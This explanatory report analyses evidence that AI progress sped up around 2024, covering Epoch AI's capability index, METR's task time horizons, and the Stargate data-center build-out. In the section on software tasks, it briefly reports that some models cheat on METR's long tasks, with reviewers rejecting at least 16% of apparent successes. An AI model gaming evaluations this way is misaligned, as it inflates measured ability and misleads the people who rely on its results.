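
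Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across these three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

The researchers tested how fragile the ranking was by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in the daily versions, and checking whether a different curve would have ranked first. Several of the smoothly steepening curves also did well on each individual measure, which makes the ranking less decisive. The researchers concluded that they couldn't pin down a precise growth rate. The held-out data therefore count against a constant pace since 2023 but leave open whether the pace jumped once or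 kept rising.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. It also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML results for models from before the reasoning era, too little to detect a bend reliably. Both explanations are reasonable. The short record makes WeirdML weak evidence against an acceleration, though it doesn't support one either.

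### Did reasoning models cause the bend?

Epoch AI updated the two lines in September 2026. The record among reasoning models had been rising by 14 points a year since o1-preview and o1-mini came out in September 2024. The record among other models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On the day the first reasoning models came out, their line stood at 137.3 and the other line at 132.6. That jump of almost 5 points equals about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

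Epoch AI sorted models into reasoning and non-reasoning crudely. It listed seven reasoning models by hand among those released up to GPT-4.5 and counted every later model as one, including some that don't reason at length. This has little effect on the fitted lines, since they include only record-setting models. A more serious concern is that the researchers chose this division when they already knew the results. Testing on held-out data prevents a curve from merely fitting noise, but it can't correct for choosing the categories in hindsight.

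It is also hard to isolate what changed in late 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges in its April report that, within a few months, labs began using more reinforcement learning, let their models use more computing power per answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. "Reasoning model" is a convenient label for models with all three changes.

The line for the other models hides something, too. A straight line at 6 points a year describes them poorly. It is about 3 points too low at GPT-4 and almost 3 points too high at Claude 3 Opus. Splitting the period at Claude 3 Opus gives a very different picture:

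| Period | Best non-reasoning model at start and end | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | GPT-4 (126.2) to Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | 0.3 points |
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) to GPT-4.5 (137.6) | 11.1 points |

In the second period, models without long reasoning improved by 11 points a year, not far short of the 14 points for reasoning models. Some of this may be a rebound from the flat year after GPT-4, as other labs caught up with and then passed it. Some of the later models in the non-reasoning group may also have benefited from the same new training methods as reasoning models without being labeled as such. Reasoning models can't account for the whole change, because the record had started to climb before any of them came out, though they account much better for the jump in the autumn.

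### Objections to the index

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes plotting benchmark scores over time and then searching the plot for speed-ups and inflection points. AI ability has no natural unit, so the ECI's convention that every 10-point gain is equally impressive depends on its logistic formula. A different formula could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others while keeping every model in the same order. Squeezing the scale above 127 points by the right amount would turn the 2024 bend into a straight line.

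The objection is correct that a bend on the ECI is a bend in the ECI's own units, and no amount of data can prove that these are the true units of ability. The scale isn't completely arbitrary, though. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-shaped logistic curve with straight segments that stop at 0% and 100%, and this predicted scores about equally well. That is reassuring about the fit, but it also means that the scores can't be used to choose between the two formulas. To remove the bend, a critic would need a formula that happens to start compressing the scale at exactly the level that models reached in early 2024, which is possible, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

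The order of the models doesn't depend on the index's units, so it provides a rough check on the steepening. For more than eleven months after GPT-4's release, no model in the data beat it. Six models, including Claude 3 Opus, then set new records in the last ten months of 2024. However, a company can set three records instead of one by releasing the same improvement in three parts, which makes the record count less reliable.

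Some people worry more about what the benchmarks test. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's April report explains that labs have targeted these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Even if most benchmark scores rise together, they needn't reflect a single underlying ability. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* raises the possibility that labs simply obtain training data for each subject in turn.

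Ho and colleagues found signs of specialization in their data. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Gemini models showed the reverse. Even so, a single number explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

Labs could also be training their models to pass particular tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks on which a major lab had published results with ten on which none had. Models scored higher on the first group by an average of 0.12 units, equal to two to three months of progress at the overall rate. Gaps of that size were fairly common when the researchers split the benchmarks at random, so the difference may be due to chance. But with only 19 benchmarks, they could easily have missed a real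 effect. An average over all models also can't show whether the gap widened in 2024, which matters for explaining a bend that year.

### Could the tests themselves have produced the bend?

The hardest objection to answer is that several measures steepened at once because the tests changed. Suppose AI ability consists of two skills, knowing facts and reasoning in steps, and reasoning has always improved faster. If early benchmarks mostly test knowledge and later ones mostly test reasoning, an index that combines them will track the slower skill at first and the faster one later, so it will steepen even though neither skill has sped up. The index's formula can't reveal this mistake because it gives each model only one ability score.

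The benchmarks' release dates make this worrying. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list in their appendix, 17 came out by November 2023 and the other 22 came out on or after April 11, 2024, three days after the best-fitting break. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, programming or multi-step tasks. The change in the index would be more gradual than these dates imply, because researchers can run new benchmarks on old models.

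The three accelerating measures are also not independent of one another. The mathematics index shares several tests with the ECI. METR's tasks are separate, but METR also combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, so its measure could show a similar bend where the two sets meet.

OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o has an ECI of 129.4, and its o1 model, released four weeks later, has 142.7. A slow change in the tests can't create a 13-point gap between models released so close together. It could exaggerate the gap if the newer tests happen to favor what o1 does well. But o1 was still much better at those tests, and nothing comparable had happened in the year after GPT-4.

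All of the mathematics index's questions belong to one subject, so a shift from knowledge to reasoning is a less plausible explanation for its bend. The skills tested may still have changed, because research-level mathematics may call for different skills from school competitions. Giving each question its own slope also allows for the possibility that newer questions separate models more sharply.

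Ho and colleagues also refitted their index 100 times, leaving out randomly chosen benchmarks each time, and the average pace of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95 of the refits. This shows that the overall trend doesn't depend on a handful of tests. The refits are much less informative about the bend, because the researchers didn't report how the slopes before and after the break varied.

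The cleanest test would use one benchmark that stayed the same throughout. WeirdML V2 comes closest among the four measures, and it is the only one that shows no acceleration. This would be expected if changing tests had produced the acceleration, but also if labs had sped up progress only on the kinds of work they were training for. A year of early data is too little to tell which explanation is right. The large gains on mathematics and programming tests after mid-2024 are hard to explain away, but the figure of "almost twice as fast" for AI ability in general deserves much less confidence.

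### Why the date moves between April and September

Analysts who fit a bent line date the change to about April 2024, while those who separate out reasoning models date it to September. Most of this difference arises because the bent-line method requires its two lines to meet.

A continuous line can only approximate a sudden jump in the record by starting to climb earlier, so that it reaches the new level at about the right time. Epoch AI's two separate lines from September 2026 show how large this effect can be. In September 2024 the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the other one and steeper by about 7.8 points a year. Extended backward, the lines cross 4.7 / 7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. A method that requires the lines to meet would therefore tend to place the meeting point months before the first reasoning model existed.

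The September date, by contrast, is the date OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, not an estimate. It enters the analysis because the researchers chose to fit a separate line to such models. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the fitted break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which excludes September. But that interval assumes that the lines meet at the break, so it can't rule out a jump in September.

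A change in the data may also have contributed. In the data behind the April estimate, Gemini 1.5 Pro appears once, with a release date of May 24, 2024 and a score of 132.3. The newer data list two versions, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from September with 132.7. The older dataset probably paired the September version's score with the May version's date. If so, a record from September was wrongly counted as one of only four between January and August 2024, the months that most affect where the fitted lines meet. Correcting the date could move the fitted break, but only a new fit would show in which direction and how far.

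The method doesn't fully account for the spring change, however. In the newer data, without the misplaced Gemini score, the record still rose by 3.5 points between Claude 3 Opus in February and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, a rate of about 11 points a year. It then jumped by 6.6 points in September. Four months is a short period, and both models' scores are uncertain by several points relative to the rest of the scale, so the size of the spring acceleration is much less certain than the size of the September jump.

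## The length of tasks AI can do starts doubling faster, 2024 to 2026

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The doubling time is a little over four months if the trend line starts in 2023, and three to four months if it starts in 2024. So growth in the time horizon also sped up around 2024, and unlike the ECI, the time horizon is measured in hours of expert work. The exact pace is much less certain than the speedup, because it depends on which tasks METR uses and where the trend line starts, and because by early 2026 METR had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do.

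### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR measures how long a task is by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it. They have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed.

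The model then tries every task several times. METR now makes six attempts per task, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight for the original measurements. METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools and see their results, and each attempt continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit. A program scores each attempt, and people check suspicious ones for cheating.

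The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

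METR's first estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two numbers determine the whole curve, giving a β of about 0.57, a 94% chance of success on a five-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one. Both estimates were about a quarter higher than the previous records of 1 hour 50 minutes and 20 minutes. This is typical, as METR finds very similar trends at the two levels. All the doubling times in this section are for the 50% estimates.

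A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks, and its chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for newcomers, and an engineer who already knew the code would need less time, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer.

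### The seven-month doubling

METR's March 2025 paper, first titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also said progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but that estimate was based on only six models.

A doubling time of d days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/d) a year. Seven months therefore means about 3.3-fold growth a year, 4.3 months about 7-fold, and 105 days about 11-fold. An acceleration looks smaller on METR's logarithmic chart than in these yearly figures, because going from seven months to three and a half raises yearly growth from about 3.3-fold to 11-fold but makes the line only twice as steep.

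In August 2025 the acceleration still looked modest. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and judged that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might handle eight-hour tasks by then, because labs were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, but GPT-5 fell far short. Rates for single years are unreliable because a year at these speeds contains only two or three doublings, so counting one model in December instead of January can change the rate a lot.

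### New tasks for the same models

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute. It then remeasured 14 of its 33 models.

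The doubling time since 2023 fell 20%, from 165 days to 131, which means the rate of doubling rose 26%. METR describes the change as 20% faster progress, using the drop in the doubling time.

Better new models had nothing to do with this change. Both estimates cover models up to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and they share most of their models. What changed was the score METR gave to each model:

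| Model | Old tasks, minutes | New tasks, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models had shorter horizons on the new tasks than on the old ones, and newer models had longer horizons, so the trend line became steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 32 months apart, the horizon doubled every 172 days on the old tasks and every 151 days on the new ones. About four-fifths of that difference comes from GPT-4's shorter horizon on the new tasks.

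The new testing software probably had only a small effect. On the old tasks, switching software cut GPT-4o's horizon from 9 minutes to 6 and o3's from 94 to 78, but raised some other models' horizons. METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, and each model's horizon differed by at most three minutes between the two.

The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR acknowledges that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval shows how much the figure might move with a completely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were in both sets. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new set better overall, which seems right given how few long tasks the old one had. Still, changing the tasks alone made the measured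 trend a quarter steeper, so a difference of that size between two analyses may come from the choice of tasks rather than from a change in AI progress.

### The start date matters more than the tasks

METR's January fits show how much depends on the first year an analyst includes:

| Models from | Tasks | Doubling time, days | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | Old | 196 | 162–223 | 3.6-fold |
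| 2019 onward | New, with old scores for the earliest models | 196 | not given | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onward | Old | 165 | 129–211 | 4.6-fold |
| 2023 onward | New | 131 | 107–161 | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onward | Old | 109 | not given | 10-fold |
| 2024 onward | New | 89 | not given | 17-fold |

Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by about a third on either set of tasks, while switching to the new tasks shortens it by only about a fifth. The start date matters this much because of the same slow year that shows up in the ECI. On the new tasks, the horizon barely grew in the eight months between the first GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and the November 2023 version (3.6 minutes). A line from the first version to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 151 days, while a line from the second, which leaves out those eight months, gives 116 days.

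Starting in 2024 is therefore the best way to describe how fast models have improved since the pause, but it exaggerates the break with the past, because some of the later growth was a rebound. A start in 2023 includes both the pause and the recovery. On the new tasks that line is 1.5 times as steep as the line since 2019, while the line since 2024 is 2.2 times as steep. The ECI's estimate of 1.85 falls between them. (These ratios understate the contrast with the early years somewhat, because the line since 2019 includes the fast period too.)

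The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days with the new tasks, but that doesn't rule out a recent speed-up. METR kept the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, lowered GPT-4's and raised those of the newest models. Lowering the middle of the trend and raising its end makes the later part steeper without changing the overall slope much. METR noticed that a straight line fitted the revised data slightly less well.

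The trend also depends on which models METR measures. METR tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and sometimes skips a release. Its 2026 updates, for example, had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Leaving out a model that would have set a record makes the trend look slower until METR measures a later one.

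### Newer models reach the ceiling

Since January 2026 the best models have gone well past Claude Opus 4.5, and the uncertainty has grown with them:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
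| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The first four rows are METR's January estimates. METR later lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. It made the change after finding a mistake in its regularization in March 2026. Regularization is a penalty that pulls the fitted curve toward a gentler slope. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, a gentler slope raises the estimated task length at which it succeeds half the time.

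These models barely changed the overall trend. As of October 2026, Metavert puts METR's doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. It was 131 days in January. The new models were much better than the old ones, but the existing trend had predicted about that much improvement. The new tasks account for 34 days of the drop from 165 days to 129, and the newer models and the March correction together account for the other two.

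*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software-engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks above and below that length, and it was running out of hard ones. The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers more than three and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress even at the faster pace.

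The lengths of these hardest tasks are also doubtful. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest. METR called the revised set "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), within about a month of releasing it. When METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, so "at least 16 hours" is best read as beyond what they can measure.

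In January, Cotra guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, Cotra had raised the guess to over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Cotra also questioned whether task length is still a meaningful measure for projects that take weeks. Several people can usefully divide up a month-long project, but not an hour of debugging. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an AI that could do any 80-hour task might be able to work through projects of almost any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a project well is itself a long and difficult job.

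METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). That rate equals about 10-fold growth a year.

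A rough calculation supports the faster pace. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 7.5-fold in less than a year, from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 40. That is almost three doublings, each taking about four months or less. If it had kept doubling every seven months, as in the old trend, it would have reached only about 17 hours. The two measurements use different tasks, so comparing them can't establish the exact rate, but the gap between 17 and 40 hours is large.

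### Are all doublings equally hard?

On the chart, going from three minutes to 30 counts as the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. It used a flexible curve to convert the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI, instead of assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty.

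That assumption holds fairly well at most lengths, but not between two and 30 minutes. In that range, difficulty hardly rises with length, so a model that can do the shorter tasks can do most of the longer ones. A small improvement in ability can therefore produce a large jump in the time horizon.

The leading models crossed this range in 2024. GPT-4o, released in May of that year, had a horizon of five or six minutes on the new tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had a horizon of about an hour. Between those two models the horizon doubled every 80 to 90 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 it doubled every 113 days. Two-model comparisons like these are crude, but the pattern fits Fithian's curve, which implies very fast growth through the easy stretch and somewhat slower growth after it. This suggests that the chart exaggerates how much AI improved in 2024. The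 easy stretch can't explain the whole acceleration, though, because 113 days is still far shorter than seven months, and by then the best models were well past that stretch.

The human times are another possible source of error. METR treats each one as exact, although it may come from very few people, and leaves out people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included these uncertainties in the calculation. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes all the human times too long or too short by the same factor changes every model's horizon by that factor too, so it doesn't affect the doubling time.

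The slope would change if the error grew with task length. This could have happened if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Those people would have finished faster than typical experts, so METR would have underestimated both the length of the hardest tasks and the horizons of the newest models. The true acceleration would then be larger than the measured one.

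### Software tasks with clear answers

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with complete instructions and a result that a program can score. Real jobs are usually messier, and METR found in its original paper that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in its set. It later found that their performance also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

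This lowers the time horizon for ordinary work, but it doesn't necessarily change the trend. If models were always five times worse at messy tasks, their horizon on such tasks would double just as often. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly in length. But progress since 2024 may have sped up more on METR's tasks than elsewhere, because they suit reinforcement learning, as do the mathematics and programming tests in the ECI.

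A lab could also improve its score by concentrating on a few skills. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, notes that only about 14 of the original tasks took people between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, the range that mattered most for several of 2025's leading models. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning projects with public descriptions, so a lab could make or buy training material for similar ones. The post offers no proof that anyone tried to raise the score this way, but OpenAI has openly worked on both skills. The resulting gains would be real, but the score would overstate how much AI had improved in general.

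Some models also cheat. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR corrects the scores of the runs it catches, so only the cheating it misses inflates a time horizon. Undetected cheating would affect the newest models most, since their horizons depend on the longest tasks.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. In one test, agents had to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code, and they produced versions that would take people weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to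 Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with the rapid doubling, but only for work where success is easy to recognize.

### One faster line or a curve that keeps steepening

The original paper found that an exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear increase in hours or a hyperbola. But the data ended in March 2025 and came largely from the slower years, so this comparison can't show whether the growth rate changed afterward. Epoch AI later compared eight curves, using the time horizon as one of its measures, but did not settle whether the pace had jumped once or kept rising.

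The 2026 measurements also give little sign of a further speed-up that year, at least in the models METR has measured. If the doubling time were still shrinking, each new group of models should lower METR's estimate for the period since 2023. That estimate fell only from 131 days to 129 between January and October, although the March correction may have hidden a small drop, and models near the ceiling are hard to measure. The 110-day doubling time reported in November falls between METR's January estimates for 2023 onward and 2024 onward, which is compatible with a fairly steady pace since 2024.

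## Stargate and the 2025 building program, from order to working compute

The benchmark index and the time horizon both started rising faster in 2024. If higher spending was the reason, companies must have bought chips, found buildings with power for them, trained models on them, and released those models before the trends changed. The building program of 2025 and 2026 is the best guide to how long this takes, because the sites are so large that outsiders can date the work from satellite images.

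### Capital spending in 2025

By Platformonomics' count, the four hyperscalers spent $416 billion in 2025, 66% more than in 2024. Amazon spent $134.7 billion of that. According to Fitzgerald, in late October Alphabet expected to spend $91–93 billion that year and Meta $70–72 billion, which leaves roughly $116–120 billion of the total for Microsoft. Other tallies come to about $410 billion, probably because they count less of the equipment that Amazon leases.

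Three of the companies raised their forecasts considerably during the year:

| Company | First forecast for 2025, $ billion | October forecast, $ billion | Rise in the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 75 | 91–93 | 23% |
| Amazon | about 100 | about 125 | 25% |
| Meta | 60–65 | 70–72 | 14% |

Alphabet raised its spending forecast in stages, and it was $85 billion in July, according to TrendForce's *Hyperscalers Ramp Up Capex Amid AI Boom, Risks Lurk* (2025). Microsoft doesn't forecast by calendar year, but it also raised its plans. In the summer it expected to spend over $30 billion in the third quarter, and it expected spending to grow more slowly in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025, when it grew 58%. It spent $34.9 billion in that quarter and then told investors that fiscal 2026 growth would exceed 58%.

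The hyperscalers did not cut back after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, released R1 in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1, although DeepSeek had far fewer chips than its American rivals. Some investors concluded that labs would need much less hardware than planned, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Alphabet's February forecast was still 43% above its 2024 spending. That first round of forecasts is weak evidence of how the companies judged DeepSeek, because they had already signed many of the contracts. The increases in July and October are better evidence, because executives had had months to reconsider.

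In the third quarter of 2025, the four companies spent over $114 billion, 18% more than in the second. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent 89% more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft Test Investors With AI-Fueled Spending Surge* (2025). Even so, Microsoft expected to be short of capacity until at least June 2026, and Alphabet expected tight supply throughout 2026. The worst shortage in 2023 had been in chip packaging, but by late 2025 Amazon thought the industry's bottleneck might be electricity.

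### Who pays for Stargate

OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank promised in *Announcing The Stargate Project* (January 21, 2025) to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". Stargate was to be a new company. Its first shareholders were OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. SoftBank would handle finances and OpenAI operations, with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman.

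Some of this was already under construction. The announcement mentioned work in Texas, which Data Center Dynamics took to be Oracle's existing project in Abilene, on a site leased from the developer Crusoe. That project, Stargate's flagship, was therefore about eight months old when Stargate began.

The new company did not work as planned. In February 2026, The Information reported that disagreements among the partners had stalled it for more than a year, according to The Financial News' *U.S. AI Data Center Project 'Stargate' Still Not Up and Running* (2026). OpenAI had first looked for sites for its own campuses, but borrowing would have been expensive. It was much cheaper for a company with better credit, such as Oracle, to sign the lease and rent the capacity to OpenAI, as Longport's *A year after the White House press conference, OpenAI's $500 billion "Stargate* explains.

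That became the main model. In July 2025 Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI, in a deal that OpenAI (2025) valued at more than $300 billion over five years. Oracle has to buy the chips long before it collects most of the rent. Not all of Oracle's capex is for OpenAI. It totaled $55.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, $5.7 billion more than Oracle had forecast, and the company planned to raise another $40 billion, according to Stan (2026). Alphabet, a far larger company, spent less than $55.7 billion in 2024. Oracle expects to spend $90–95 billion in the following fiscal year, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of its September 2026 earnings call.

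The newest and largest site relies on a chip supplier's credit. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build with at least 10 gigawatts of new power supply. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia would reportedly cover up to $105 billion. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts to be ready in 2028 and construction to continue until 2032, so the campus can't affect any model for at least another year.

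### Ten gigawatts on paper

The January announcement gave a target in dollars, but OpenAI later described its goal as 10 gigawatts by 2029. In September 2025 it expected to secure all 10 gigawatts by the end of the year. In April 2026 it announced that it had done so, a few months later than forecast but years before the 2029 deadline.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explains that the 10 gigawatts are signed contracts, and that Stargate has become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data-center plans. The "secured" capacity has therefore not necessarily been built. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, OpenAI signed for three of the 10 gigawatts in the 90 days before the announcement, including two from Amazon, which wasn't one of Stargate's original partners.

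Far less was running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) originally put Abilene at 0.6 gigawatts in April 2026, with nothing yet in operation at the six other US sites. Within a week Epoch AI halved the figure to 0.3, after Oracle wrote that only 200 megawatts was in use. (Oracle's number covers the computing equipment, or IT power. The larger one is total facility power, which includes cooling and lighting.)

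| Site | Construction began | Planned facility power, gigawatts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | spring 2024 | 1.2 | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | summer 2025 | 2.0 | Nothing running in July 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | summer 2025 | 1.2 | Nothing running in July 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | late 2025 | 2.2 | Under construction in September 2026 |
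| Saline Township, Michigan | late 2025 | 1.4 | Foundation work in spring 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | late 2025 | under 0.3 | Some land cleared by spring 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | early 2026 | 1.3 | Foundation work in spring 2026 |

The July entries come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* gives the end of 2028 as the projected date for that site.

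Abilene probably reached its full 1.2 gigawatts in November 2026. That is about an eighth of the 10-gigawatt goal, and the site's estimated capital cost of $31.2 billion is about 6% of the $500 billion. These figures somewhat understate what OpenAI and its partners have done, because OpenAI also rents computers from Microsoft, CoreWeave and others, and the partners have already spent money on the unfinished sites. The deadline is still years away, and Epoch AI thinks there is enough time to meet it. But almost two years after the announcement, Abilene is the only one of the seven sites known to be doing useful work, and Crusoe had started building it before the announcement.

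OpenAI has also changed its plans. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reported that the two companies had dropped an expansion of Abilene to about 2 gigawatts. Microsoft took the neighboring site instead. OpenAI paused a British project because of energy costs and abandoned one in Norway. In September 2025, it said that SoftBank's Lordstown site would be running in 2026, but satellite images from spring 2026 showed no large data center under construction there.

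### Abilene from bare land to full capacity

Epoch AI dates construction mainly from satellite images, which it checks against permits and company statements. It counts the cooling units outside a building to estimate how much equipment they can cool. The real cooling capacity can be half or double the estimate, although Epoch AI found that its estimates were almost exactly right at the two sites where it knew the true figure. When it has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts working 150 days after its roof is finished, so some of its opening dates are informed guesses.

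The Abilene site is unusually well documented. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The dates for the power permit and the start of work on the buildings come from *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an article by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects.

| Date | Stage | Compute in full use, thousand H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
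| May 2024 | Crews start clearing land | 0 |
| August 2024 | Texas approves a 360-megawatt gas plant on the site | 0 |
| September 2024 | The first two buildings start going up | 0 |
| June 2025 | Oracle delivers the first racks of chips | 0 |
| September 2025 | Building 1 in full use | 127 |
| December 2025 | Building 2 in full use | 255 |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 in use (estimate) | 509 |
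| September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 in use | 764 |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 in use (estimate) | 1,019 |

The first building took 16 months from land clearing to full use, and the whole campus took about 29. The last row is the least certain because Oracle confirmed on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings but gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI extrapolated from how long the earlier buildings had taken.

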